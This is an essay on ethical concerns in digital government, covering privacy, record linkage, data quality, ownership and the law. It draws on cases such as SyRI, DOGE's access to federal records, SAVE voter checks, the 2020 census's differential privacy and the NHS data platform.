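# Ethical concerns in digital government: privacy, data quality, transparency and accountability when public bodies use AI, big data and blockchain

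## Digital government, evidence-based policy and the list of ethical concerns

Digital government is the use of information technology by public bodies to make policy, decide individual cases and deliver services. The older term, electronic government, survives mostly in official strategies, and Wimmer, Viale Pereira and colleagues (2020) treat the two as synonyms in *Transforming Government by Leveraging Disruptive Technologies*. Researchers often divide the history of digital government into stages. Government 1.0 put forms and information online, Government 2.0 added social media and public participation, and in Government 3.0 public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI), very large data sets, sensors and blockchain to tailor services and inform decisions.

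The ethical concerns predate AI, big data and blockchain. An official with a paper file on someone can misread it, pass it on or refuse to show it. With newer systems, an official can search more files at once, and software takes over more of the judgement.

### What the technologies do

Big data is a loose name for data sets that are hard to handle with an ordinary database. The usual definition comes from the analyst Doug Laney, who in 2001 identified three features: volume (how much data there is), velocity (how fast it arrives) and variety (how many forms it takes). Young, Smith and Zheng (2020), in *Call Me BIG PAPA*, illustrate variety by contrasting records with fixed fields, such as a name and a postcode, with free text, audio and video. Between these they place items such as a phone photograph stored with its time and location. A city transport department uses big data when it combines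 ticket records, satellite positions of buses and road-camera images to find out where buses run late.

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from past examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. A tax office might give such a program ten years of audited returns. The program works out which features went with underpayment, then gives each new return a risk score, a number for how likely the return is to be wrong. Auditors then check the returns with the highest scores first. A high score means that the return resembles past returns that were wrong, so someone still has to find out whether the taxpayer did anything wrong.

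A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and generates text in response to requests. A benefits officer can ask one to summarise a long letter, and a claimant can ask a chatbot which form to fill in. The answer may be false even if it reads fluently.

A blockchain is a shared ledger. Each new block of entries contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the block before it, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the original. Rewriting an old entry therefore breaks the match with the next block, and every other holder of a copy can detect it. A land registry could share such a ledger with banks and notaries so that all see the same sales history. The fingerprints reveal later tampering, but not mistakes in the original entry, such as a clerk typing the wrong owner. Olnes, Ubacht and Janssen, in *Blockchain in government* (2017), called the benefits claimed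 for blockchain in the literature "often exaggerated". Some scepticism seems right where a single agency already runs a register that everyone accepts.

### Preparing policy and deciding cases

Public bodies use these tools for two different purposes, illustrated by two American cases from before the internet. Both appear in *Four Ethical Issues of the Information Age*, a short 1986 essay by Richard Mason, a professor of management information sciences, that became a founding text of information ethics. In the first case, Florida's legislature suspected that the state's building codes were too strict and left taxpayers paying for facilities that stood half empty. For one of the resulting studies, monitors sat in the bathrooms of Tallahassee Community College at least one day a week and noted the use of toilets, mirrors and sinks every 15 seconds. Students and staff were furious, but the results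 were not used to make decisions about any of them. The state was preparing policy and wanted a better general rule.

Massachusetts welfare officials sent tapes of recipients' Social Security numbers to about 117 banks to find anyone with more savings than the rules allowed. The first pass produced about 1,600 potential violators. Officials were using the data to decide individual cases, because each match pointed to a particular person who might lose a benefit.

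An error in a policy study shifts an average, so many people each bear a little of the consequence, and another analyst with the same data may catch it. When an agency makes an error in an individual case, one household bears the full consequence. If the agency runs a matching program that is right 99 times in 100 on 100,000 claimants, it gets 1,000 of them wrong. It is also easy to move from studying policy to deciding cases, because the linked file that a ministry used to count how many people underclaim can, with a different query, produce a list of names.

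Evidence-based policymaking belongs to the first use. It means choosing and revising policy on the basis of research, data and evaluation that others can check. (The similar phrase "evidence-based AI policy" often means regulating AI itself on the basis of evidence, which is a separate subject.) A decision can be data-driven without being evidence-based, although Wimmer and colleagues, following earlier work on Government 3.0, combine the two terms in the phrase "data-driven evidence-based decision making". If a city closes a street to cars because a dashboard turned red, the decision is data-driven, but it is evidence-based only if somebody can inspect how the dashboard works and later find out whether the closure helped.

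### From Mason's four issues to ten concerns

Mason put the ethics of information under four headings and posed each as a set of questions.

- **Privacy:** what must people reveal about themselves, to whom and with what safeguards?
- **Accuracy:** who answers for errors in information, and how does the injured party get redress?
- **Property:** who owns information, and who owns the channels that carry it?
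- **Accessibility:** what information does a person or an organisation have a right to obtain?

The initials spell PAPA, which helped the list to last. His chief privacy concern was the merging of files, because someone may willingly give one fact to one office and another to a second without wanting anybody to hold both. He treated accuracy as a matter of life and death. In 1980 a weather buoy off New England was out of service, the government's forecast put a storm several miles from its true path, and a lobster boat sailed into 60-foot waves that washed a crewman overboard. He also cited studies of the national crime database that American police consulted nearly 400,000 times a day. The studies found errors in more than 4% of its stolen-vehicle entries, 6% of its warrant entries and perhaps half of the local criminal histories.

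Later authors have mostly added to Mason's four headings and seldom removed any. Young and colleagues proposed three more for the age of big data: behavioural surveillance, interpretation and governance. They concede that all three have roots in the original four. Interpretation, for instance, grows out of accuracy, because software can misinterpret a genuine record, such as when it scores a sarcastic product review as praise. *Five ethical issues in the big data analytics age* (Richardson, Petter and Carter, 2021) added one heading, society.

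The list that concerns government most directly came from Alexander Ronzhyn and Maria Wimmer, then both at the University of Koblenz-Landau in Germany. They published it in a literature review on the ethics of disruptive technologies, in the proceedings of a February 2019 conference in Athens, IARIA's *The Thirteenth International Conference on Digital Society and eGovernments*. They reviewed 74 articles, 27 on AI and 47 on big data, and identified ten concerns. The sample had no separate group of articles on blockchain, although Wimmer and colleagues counted it among the disruptive technologies in a paper the following year. A literature review of this kind measures what scholars write about, and people affected by government systems might rank their concerns differently.

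The field still discusses Mason's issues, mostly under new names. Accuracy has become data quality, property has become information ownership, and accessibility has become inclusivity. The concerns behind these terms have also changed. Mason's discussion of property covered programmers copying experts' knowledge into software and the crowding of the airwaves, while the current debate about ownership in government is largely about who controls the records the state keeps on its citizens. His section on access dealt with literacy and the price of searching a commercial database, whereas inclusivity is about who can use a public service at all.

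Mason's essay has no heading for other current concerns, such as transparency, human review and value alignment (whether a system serves the aims it ought to serve). This is probably because the systems it discusses mostly stored data, matched records and made forecasts. When software ranks claimants, people want to know how it ranked them and who can overrule it.

### Weak points in the list

Ronzhyn and Wimmer's list has no separate entry for discrimination. Its entries for data quality and inclusivity cover biased records and exclusion, but discrimination can occur even when none of the listed problems does. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a benefits system that rejects every applicant who has been out of work for more than six consecutive months. Even if the records are correct, anyone can read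 the rule, and the website works for everybody, the rule may still turn away women who took maternity leave.

The date does not excuse the gap either. *Report on Ethical Tensions and Social Impacts*, an EU-funded study by Ryan, Brey and colleagues, listed algorithmic bias, discrimination and inequality separately in September 2019. Also in 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues read 84 sets of AI ethics principles from governments, companies and other bodies. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they found agreement on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. There was no agreement on how to put the principles into practice, and a longer list would not have solved that problem.

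Trust, by contrast, is on the list but probably should not be, because a public body can provide privacy and accuracy, while trust is how people may respond afterwards. OECD's *The role of data in building trust* likewise treats trust as something governments build by handling data ethically, protecting privacy, being open and reducing risks. An agency can raise trust directly with an advertising campaign, but if its system is bad, the campaign makes matters worse. Trust is still worth measuring as a symptom, because people who distrust an office withhold information from it, and its records then deteriorate.

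The list understandably omits language models, since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, more than three years after the Athens conference. The omission still matters because these models shift control away from the agency. An agency that rents a language model usually doesn't know what data went into it, as it would if it had trained its own risk model. The model's explanation of an answer may also bear no relation to how it produced that answer. New York City offered business owners a chatbot of this kind, MyCity, without testing it enough on local law, and it wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

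### Five kinds of system under one word

"AI" in the titles of these studies covers technologies that have little in common. Rystrøm and colleagues sort them into five classes, separating them only where a technical difference changes what a citizen, an official or an auditor can do. A system changes class if people can no longer read its rules, but not if it only becomes more accurate.

| Class | What sets it apart | Example |
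|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write the rules | Benefit eligibility platforms in Florida, Texas and California |
| Glass-box | Software learns the rules from data, and experts can still read them | The child-welfare screening score of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 1 to 20 |
| Black-box | Software learns rules that even experts cannot usefully inspect | Amazon's abandoned résumé screener (a company's system) |
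| General-purpose | An outside provider usually trains the model on broad data, and the agency adapts it | New York City's MyCity chatbot |
| Agentic | The system pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems | Estonia's Bürokratt, an early version still in development |

The same ethical concern has to be handled differently in each row. An auditor can look up the weight that the Allegheny model gives to each fact about a family, but has to run test cases through a black-box system and examine the outputs. Checking an agent's finished outputs comes too late, so somebody has to be able to step in while it runs. Even in the top row, thousands of hand-written rules can interact in ways that nobody foresaw. The failures of the American benefit platforms typically came from rules that programmers had coded wrongly, with no machine learning involved.

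Much of the research ignores these differences. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 of the most-cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. In 50 of them (55%), they could not tell what kind of system the researchers had studied. In 31%, the researchers motivated the work with one kind of system but studied another, and in 41% they drew conclusions wider than their evidence allowed. Nineteen papers clearly dealt with black-box systems, eleven with general-purpose ones and none with agents. Selecting by citations works against recent papers, which partly explains the lack of papers on agents. If anything, the error rates are too low, because the second reader of each paper could remove a criticism but not add one. A finding that "AI" in government lacks transparency is therefore hard to use without knowing which kind of system in the table it concerns.

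### The law in the background

Most of the concerns rest on two bodies of law, data protection law and administrative law. Data protection law governs what an organisation may do with information about identifiable people. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, a public body needs a legal ground for using personal data, normally a task that legislation gives it and only rarely the person's consent. It must collect no more data than it needs, keep the data accurate and secure, and observe purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. People can see their records and have mistakes corrected, and the regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The United States has no general statute of this kind, though its Privacy Act of 1974 covers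 many federal records. Administrative law governs the decision itself, whatever data went into it. Officials must stay within their legal powers, give reasons, and hear the person before deciding against them, and a court or tribunal can set aside a decision that falls short. Details vary by country, but Rystrøm and colleagues find a duty to give reasons for consequential decisions in most democratic systems. Both bodies of law protect the individual claimant more than the public at large. Data protection law does not cover statistics that identify nobody, and a ministry preparing a general rule does not usually have to hear each person the rule will affect.

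## Privacy when government records are linked and reused

Informational privacy is a person's claim that others should collect, use and pass on information about them only in appropriate ways. It differs from secrecy, which depends on how many people know a fact. Neighbours, the postal service and the tax office all know someone's home address, but the address can still do harm in the hands of a violent former partner. Privacy also differs from security, which means keeping out people who lack permission. An agency with excellent security still violates privacy if it gives permission to the wrong people. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the files of federal employees, has failed at both security and privacy. Hackers once stole its data on about 20 million people. In 2025 the agency gave administrator-level access to 20 people who had not completed the required privacy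 training, according to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026).

### Privacy as appropriate flow

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave the best-known account of what "appropriate" means here in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argued that every social setting has norms about which information belongs in it and how that information may be shared. A flow of information is described by the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or under legal compulsion. A flow that breaks the norms of the original setting violates privacy, even if no recipient passes the information on. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a doctor who may share a patient's symptoms and family history with a colleague to help with a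 diagnosis, but not the patient's name.

On this account, some reuse of data is wrong even though it reveals no secret. In 2005, officials in 65 Dutch municipalities ran a project called Waterproof, which compared water companies' consumption figures with the living arrangements of people on social assistance. A flat that uses almost no water may have no one living in it. Neither fact was secret, since the water company already knew the consumption and the municipality already knew the address. But the meter readings were meant for billing, and the project used them as evidence of where and with whom people lived. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) records that the Dutch data protection authority criticised the linkage.

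Even a critical article, *The danger of contextual integrity*, describes contextual integrity as possibly the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. An obvious weakness is that existing norms may be bad, or may not exist yet for a new technology. Nissenbaum's answer is that a new flow can be better than an old one if it serves the aims of the setting, but then the judgment depends mostly on a moral argument about those aims. Her later paper, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), takes up the harder case of data so raw that no norm seems to apply to them, such as bare GPS coordinates. Similarly, no norm seems to apply to a meter reading until somebody uses it to work out whether a flat is empty.

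Purpose limitation is the closest legal principle to this idea, but it is narrower because it compares only the old purpose with the new one. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 lets an agency disclose a record without consent for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose of collection. Which uses qualify therefore depends largely on how broadly the agency words that purpose. "Preventing fraud" allows far more uses than "administering housing benefit".

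### How record linkage works

Linking is easy if two databases hold the same reliable identifier, such as a Social Security number, because the software only has to look for equal numbers. Without one, it compares ordinary details:

1. Clean both files, so that "St." and "Street" or two date formats no longer look different.
2. Narrow the search. Two files of a million records each make a trillion possible pairs, so the software compares only records that share, say, a birth year and a district.
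3. Compare each remaining pair field by field: surname, date of birth, sex, address.
4. Score the pair according to how telling each agreement is.
5. Accept pairs above an upper threshold, reject those below a lower one and send the rest to a clerk.
6. Merge the accepted pairs into one record with the contents of both.

The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the usual scoring method in 1969. For each field, *m* is the probability that two records agree if they belong to the same person, and *u* is the probability that they agree if they belong to different people. Agreement adds log(*m*/*u*) to the score. Two records of the same person nearly always agree on sex, but so do half of all pairs of records from different people, so the ratio is only about 2. Two strangers share an exact date of birth roughly once in 30,000 pairs, so agreement on it adds far more to the score.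 Wrong matches still happen, which is a data quality problem.

People can be identified from records that don't include their names. In a postcode area with 10,000 residents whose birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 2 × 80 × 365 = 58,400 possible combinations of sex and birth date, and about 84% of residents have a combination that nobody else in the area shares. If a health file without names lists postcode, sex and birth date, anyone with a population register can match most of its records to names.

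Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, extended this reasoning to files that cover only a sample of the population. An organisation that releases a sample can argue that a match proves little, because someone outside the sample might have the same details. The researchers built a statistical model to estimate how likely a match is to be correct, and tested it on 210 populations. They estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any data set. TechCentral.ie reported that their online tool gave an 86% chance of correct re-identification in one example using only sex, marital status, date of birth and postcode. These figures are estimates of what is possible, and an attacker still needs a second file that links the same attributes to names. Governments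 often have such a file with 15 attributes, while strangers rarely do.

### SyRI

The Dutch government linked records on a large scale in SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "system risk indication"), a tool for finding benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Legislation authorised it in 2014, after years of less formal precursors. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, would ask the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run it for a particular project.

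They could use 17 categories of data: work, fines and sanctions, tax, property, grounds for exclusion from benefits, trade, housing, identity, civic integration duties, compliance history, education funding, pensions, duties to return to work, debts, benefits and subsidies, permits, and whether the person had health insurance. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, said it was hard to think of personal data the list left out.

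A project ran in four steps:

1. The participating bodies sent their files to a foundation called the Benefits Intelligence Agency, which merged them and replaced names, citizen service numbers and addresses with codes. It kept a key file that showed which code stood for whom.
2. Software checked the coded records against a risk model. Each indicator carried points, with more for rarer circumstances, and a total above a preset cut-off produced a potential hit. Parliamentary papers gave a few examples of indicators, such as a person with several lock-up garages who registered multiple vehicles in a short time.
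3. The foundation decoded the hits and sent them to the ministry, where analysts at the labour inspectorate picked out the people worth investigating. It destroyed its own files within four weeks.
4. The minister sent a risk report on each of these people to the participating bodies, and to the police or prosecutors if they asked and needed it for their duties. The report could stay in a register for two years.

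The government announced each project in its official gazette, but it had no duty to tell anyone that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed. The codes used in the first two steps hid the identities of low scorers from officials, but the software still profiled those people.

Civil society groups, a trade union federation and two writers challenged the law. The Hague District Court ruled on 5 February 2020 under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A state may interfere with that right if the interference has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as the country's economic wellbeing.

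The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing social need, citing undisputed figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. They also found the law's stated purpose specific enough. But they ruled the law disproportionate, mainly for two reasons. First, the government kept the risk model and its indicators secret to stop citizens from adapting to them. The judges therefore could not check its claim that SyRI was a "simple decision tree". They also could not rule out bias, and officials had so far used SyRI only in what they called problem districts. Second, SyRI used a very large amount of data without any independent review beforehand. Each body checked only whether its own files were necessary, and no outsider assessed the combined file.

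The court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, but it left in place the more general article that lets public bodies exchange data to combat fraud. It did not order the government to publish the models or destroy the data. The judgment therefore leaves room for another linkage law with fewer categories of data, an open model and an independent check. The judges expressly said that risk profiling was not unlawful in itself, although the judgment is sometimes read as a ban on it.

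### The consolidation of American federal records

American law on linked records grew out of a similar fear. In the 1960s officials proposed a federal data centre that would combine the files of many agencies, and the public outcry led to the Privacy Act. In 1988 Congress also required written agreements for computer matching, and stated that nothing in the new law authorised a national data bank. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

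US federal policy now favors linking government records. In the executive order *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* of 20 March, Trump (2025) told agency heads to give federal officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" so that they could find waste, fraud and abuse. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) adds that this includes consolidating records across agencies, and that the federal government should have "unfettered access" to data from state programs that it funds. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected in *Pitfalls of Trump's Info Silo Executive Order Compromise Privacy* that the order goes against good security practice and helps deportation more than efficiency. A House bill, *H.R. 6749* (2025), would write the order into statute.

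Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk led at first, gained access to the Social Security Administration's files in early 2025. In April a district judge restricted them to limited, anonymised data and required training and vetting, but the Supreme Court suspended that order in June. Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026) reports that the government corrected its statements to the courts in January 2026, admitting that a DOGE employee had signed an agreement to share Social Security data with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. Staff had also used an unauthorised server, and the agency still did not know everything they had taken or shared.

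In April 2026 a federal appeals court called these admissions "alarming" but lifted the original restrictions, because the unions and retiree groups that brought the case had not shown, on the evidence available in 2025, that irreparable harm was likely. The government argued in the Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court's April 14 Order* (2026) that the case was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team. The judge rejected the motion in June, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration* (2026), so the plaintiffs can keep seeking evidence about what happened.

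In the clearest ruling against DOGE's access to government records, Judge Denise Cote held on 20 October 2026 that OPM had broken the Privacy Act's disclosure and security rules by giving DOGE access to personnel records. She found no evidence that plans to modernise OPM's systems had prompted the access. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, notes that OPM had already withdrawn the access and that the judge will decide on a remedy later. The ruling came 21 months after DOGE gained access, so it can do little for anyone whose records had already been copied.

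**Citizenship checks.** The government has won the most important round of litigation so far, over a system called SAVE. Congress created SAVE in 1986 to let agencies check the immigration status of non-citizens who applied for certain benefits. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected it to Social Security records so that states could check their voter rolls. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes the process. A state uploads voters' names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers, and can submit thousands of voters at once. Homeland Security passes the data to the Social Security Administration, which compares it with its own files and reports whether the number, name and birth date each match, and whether the person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead. If the state supplied only part of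 a number, Homeland Security receives all nine digits for its own records. The state then asks for proof from anyone whose citizenship the system cannot confirm.

People gave their details to register for a pension scheme, and officials now use them to question their right to vote. In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the new system under the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and administrative law. The appeals court refused to suspend her ruling, but the U.S. Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September, so the system can run while the appeal continues. In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the majority reasoned that a 1996 immigration law probably overrides the privacy statutes because it allows Homeland Security to request and receive citizenship information "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. Three justices dissented. The decision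 is provisional because it rests on a prediction of who will win the appeal.

SyRI was also authorized by statute, but a court still struck it down. In the Netherlands the European Convention ranks above ordinary legislation, so judges can set aside an act of parliament that permits too much. The US Privacy Act is itself ordinary legislation, so Congress can override its purpose limitation with a later act, even a carelessly drafted one.

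### Pooling data that the state already holds

Both governments defended pooling records in much the same way. They argued that the state already holds the records lawfully and that fraud takes money meant for people in need. They also argued that comparing records exposes fraud that separate offices cannot see, and that safeguards can limit the comparison to that purpose, so honest people have nothing to lose.

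The premise that the state already holds the data lawfully treats the state as one holder. On Nissenbaum's account, a tax inspector and a welfare officer are different recipients, and people dealt with each on different terms. Defenders can reply, as the Dutch government did, that officials only look for discrepancies between facts already on file, and that someone who gives two offices conflicting information has no right to stop them from comparing it. That is a good reply for a contradiction about a single fact, such as a claimant's address. It doesn't justify a score calculated from debts, garages and education, because no office held that score before the software produced it.

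Critics accept that fraud is costly but object that the total doesn't show how much of the problem linking records would solve. SyRI's opponents also argued that its projects had produced no results. The judges in The Hague replied that a government need not prove in advance that a tool works. That is fair for a first trial, but less persuasive here because officials had already used SyRI or a precursor in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014.

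SyRI's opponents wanted stricter checks when people apply, instead of pooled records. Those checks miss later changes, such as a partner moving in, and the court found too little evidence that they would be enough. Narrow matching is a better alternative. Massachusetts matched welfare recipients against bank accounts to test one fact against one rule, and Dutch courts had accepted exchanges of limited sets of data before SyRI. The need to catch fraud supports such matches, made one at a time for a stated reason, far better than it supports a general pool.

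Events have weakened the premise about safeguards the most. SyRI had deletion deadlines and duties of confidentiality on paper. The Social Security Administration also had access rules, and staff brought in to look for fraud got around them. Defenders of linking records may answer that abuse is a reason to enforce the rules, and that a legislature can openly choose a new purpose for the data, as the Supreme Court's majority thinks Congress did in 1996. But a pooled file remains after the officials who promised to use it for only one purpose have left. Separate files are clumsy to use, which protects people even when officials behave badly.

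The Hague court thought it plausible that people will give the state less data if they distrust how their data is handled, which harms honest claimants too. False matches harm some honest people directly. According to *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (Knutson, 2026), Texas ran its voter roll through SAVE and flagged 2,724 people as potential non-citizens, and counties later confirmed that at least 578 of them were citizens. Defenders point out that a flag only starts an inquiry. But the Supreme Court's majority, which sided with the government, accepted that having to produce extra proof of citizenship is an injury that lets a voter sue.

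### Differential privacy and the 2020 census

Published government statistics can also reveal information about individuals, even to people with no access to the underlying records. Suppose a town reports 20 benefit claimants on a street in May and 19 in June. A neighbour who knows that only one resident moved out in that time can guess that this person was claiming benefits. A computer can apply the same kind of reasoning to thousands of detailed tables to reconstruct whole records.

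Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on such inferences, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. Take two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a certain person and the other does not. A randomised method M of producing statistics is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

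Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Any published result is almost equally likely whether or not a particular person is in the data. The number ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be, and a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.5, they can differ by a factor of at most e^0.5, about 1.65. Someone who thought it 50% likely that a particular person was in the data can then be at most about 62% sure after seeing the result.

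For a simple count, the standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off evenly on both sides. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε, here 2. Its standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8. In a census block of 20 people, that is 14% of the population, and about one such block in twelve would be off by more than 5 people. In a county of 100,000, it is a negligible 0.003%.

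This holds if the statisticians add noise to the county figure directly. If they instead add up noisy counts for 5,000 blocks of 20 people each, the errors partly cancel, but the error in the total still has a standard deviation of 200. Each further statistic also weakens the privacy guarantee, because the epsilons add. Ten counts with an epsilon of 0.5 each have a combined epsilon of 5, which raises the factor from 1.65 to 148.

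The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after an experiment on its 2010 tables. In 2010 it had protected privacy by swapping some households' records between areas, while leaving the population of each block exact. Its researchers used the published tables to reconstruct a record for each of 308 million residents, linked these records to commercial data with names, and confirmed the identities of about 52 million people, or 17%. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, answered that random guessing would produce many of the same matches. Their objection is reasonable for people who resemble their neighbours, but guessing works much less well for a family that is the only one of its ethnic group in a block, and such a family also has more reason to worry about being identified.

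Users of the data complained instead about lost accuracy, because officials draw electoral districts out of blocks, and small towns and tribal areas depend on small counts for planning and funding. Alabama sued in March 2021, and a three-judge federal court refused in June to stop the Bureau. By then the Bureau had responded to such complaints by raising epsilon to about 17 for the redistricting data on people, which made the data more accurate. At that level the formal privacy guarantee is close to meaningless, since e^17 is about 24 million. However, the Bureau spread the total over a great many tables, and the noise in each still hinders an attacker. Some critics say the figures are too noisy and others say they are too weakly protected, and both can be true of the smallest blocks.

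The Census Bureau published the 2020 figures with the noise included, and the debate is now about the 2030 census. In September 2025, Republican groups in Florida challenged the method in federal court. The method cannot have changed each state's number of seats in the House of Representatives, because the Bureau added no noise to the state population totals.

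## Information ownership and the right to correct a record, including on blockchains

In the debate about digital government, information ownership usually means a person's power to see and correct the data that the state holds about them and to restrict its use. It rarely means legal title. It also raises the question of who may profit from that data.

A person can keep their privacy and still lack this power. In March 2003 the US Justice Department exempted the national crime database, whose errors had worried Mason in the 1980s, from the Privacy Act's duty to keep records accurate and complete. It argued that investigators cannot know in advance which information will prove accurate or relevant. If a police officer stops a driver and finds a warrant in the database, the information has gone where the law meant it to go, so nobody has violated the driver's privacy. But if the warrant is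 really for someone else, the driver cannot use the Act to force a correction. (A separate procedure lets people challenge their own criminal history records.)

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have mistakes in their records corrected and can restrict the use of data while its accuracy is disputed. In *Deldits* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice applied the right of correction to a Hungarian asylum register. Hungary had recognised an Iranian man as a refugee in 2014 because he was transgender, yet it registered him as female and later refused to change the entry without proof of surgery. The court held that he was entitled to an accurate entry and that Hungary could not require proof of surgery.

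The right of correction has limits. In an earlier case, *Nowak* (2017), the same court decided that a trainee accountant's exam script was his personal data but that he could not "correct" his wrong answers, because the script accurately recorded what he had written. Similarly, a claimant can usually correct the facts behind a caseworker's opinion but not the opinion itself. The right to erasure is weaker still against the state, because it does not apply where an agency needs the data for a task assigned to it by law.

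### Data as property

Some writers want people to own their data outright. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl argued in *Radical Markets* (2018) that technology companies get valuable data for free and should pay the people who produce it. Ownership would also give people a stronger remedy, because an owner can sue a trespasser without proving loss. In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, a Google company, the records of 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. The UK's data regulator found that the trust had broken data protection law but did not fine it. A claim for damages on the patients' behalf failed in the Court of Appeal in 2024.

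English law does not treat patients as owners of their medical information. In 1999 the Court of Appeal allowed a company called Source Informatics to buy anonymised prescription data from pharmacists and sell it to drug makers. The court held that patients had no property in the information, so they could not veto its sale or claim a share of the proceeds.

The best objection to treating personal data as property is that data about one person often describes others. In 1998 Iceland passed a law to build a national database of health records, and the government later licensed a genetics company, deCODE, to run it for profit. A student, Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir, asked the authorities to keep her dead father's records out of the database. Iceland's Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that she could object on her own behalf, because people could infer facts about her from his hereditary traits. The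 database was never finished. If her father had owned his records and sold them, he would have sold information about her too.

Individual sellers would also have little bargaining power. In 2019 the accountancy firm EY estimated that a well-organised set of NHS records could be worth about £5 billion a year commercially, or about £91 for each of 55 million patients. But a buyer loses almost nothing if one patient refuses, so an individual has little chance of negotiating even that much. Posner and Weyl proposed unions to address this problem by bargaining for their members. A union might work against a company that needs willing suppliers, but it has much less leverage against a tax office, which can demand data by law, or a benefits office, whose claimants need the money.

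Another drawback of property is that owners can sell it. Someone who sold their medical record for £91 might no longer be able to correct it. The GDPR's rights of access and correction avoid this because they stay with the person whatever happens to the file. These control rights are therefore better than property for records that officials use to decide cases. Their main weakness is that people can't challenge a record they don't know exists, and under SyRI nobody had to tell them. They also barely cover profit, which legislation and contracts have to settle separately.

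### Collective claims

Individuals hold both property and control rights over data, but data can also harm a group. From 1990, members of the Havasupai tribe gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University, a public university, for work on diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins, and the findings on origins contradicted the tribe's own account. The consent forms were so broad that it was open to dispute whether they covered these studies. In 2010 the university paid 41 members $700,000 and returned the samples. Removing one member's name or sample would not have protected the tribe from conclusions about all its members.

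Māori data sovereignty is the best-developed answer to such problems. Its supporters argue that data about Māori people, language and resources is a *taonga*, or treasure, over which the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi guarantees Māori authority. They want Māori to help decide what the state collects, how it interprets the results and who benefits. They usually describe Māori authority over the data as guardianship, which does not include a right to sell it.

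New Zealand's 2018 census helped their case. Only about 68% of Māori returned a form, compared with 83% of the whole population. Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, judged its data on *iwi* (tribes) too poor to publish as official statistics, so the tribes lost figures they needed for planning. In 2019 the agency signed an agreement with a group of iwi leaders that commits both sides to work as equals on data.

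Collective control raises the question of who speaks for the group. In the 2013 census about one in six people of Māori descent did not know their iwi, and others belong to several. A leader may also want to withhold data when a member wants to take part in a study. Collective authority is more convincing for statistics and research, which describe the group, than for one person's benefit file, where the claimant should have the final say.

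### The NHS platform and Palantir

Control is harder to maintain when a private company runs the system. The NHS Federated Data Platform connects data, such as waiting lists, bed numbers and operating theatre schedules, that English hospitals keep in separate systems, so staff can search it in one place. Powell (2026) explains in *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that each participating hospital trust and regional care board has its own version and is legally responsible for the data in it. NHS England, the national body, runs another version for planning. In November 2023 it awarded the platform contract to a consortium led by Palantir, an American data analytics company that also does military work.

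The official notice on Contracts Finder (2024) describes a platform "owned and controlled by the NHS". The terms on data largely support this. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, Palantir may process data only as an NHS body directs. It may not market the data, even in anonymised form, or use it to develop its own products, for example by training an AI model. The data must stay in the UK. NHS England at first blacked out the whole section on protecting personal data, so the public could not check the terms. It published the section about four months after the award, and HSJ, a health-service trade journal, found no "smoking gun" in it.

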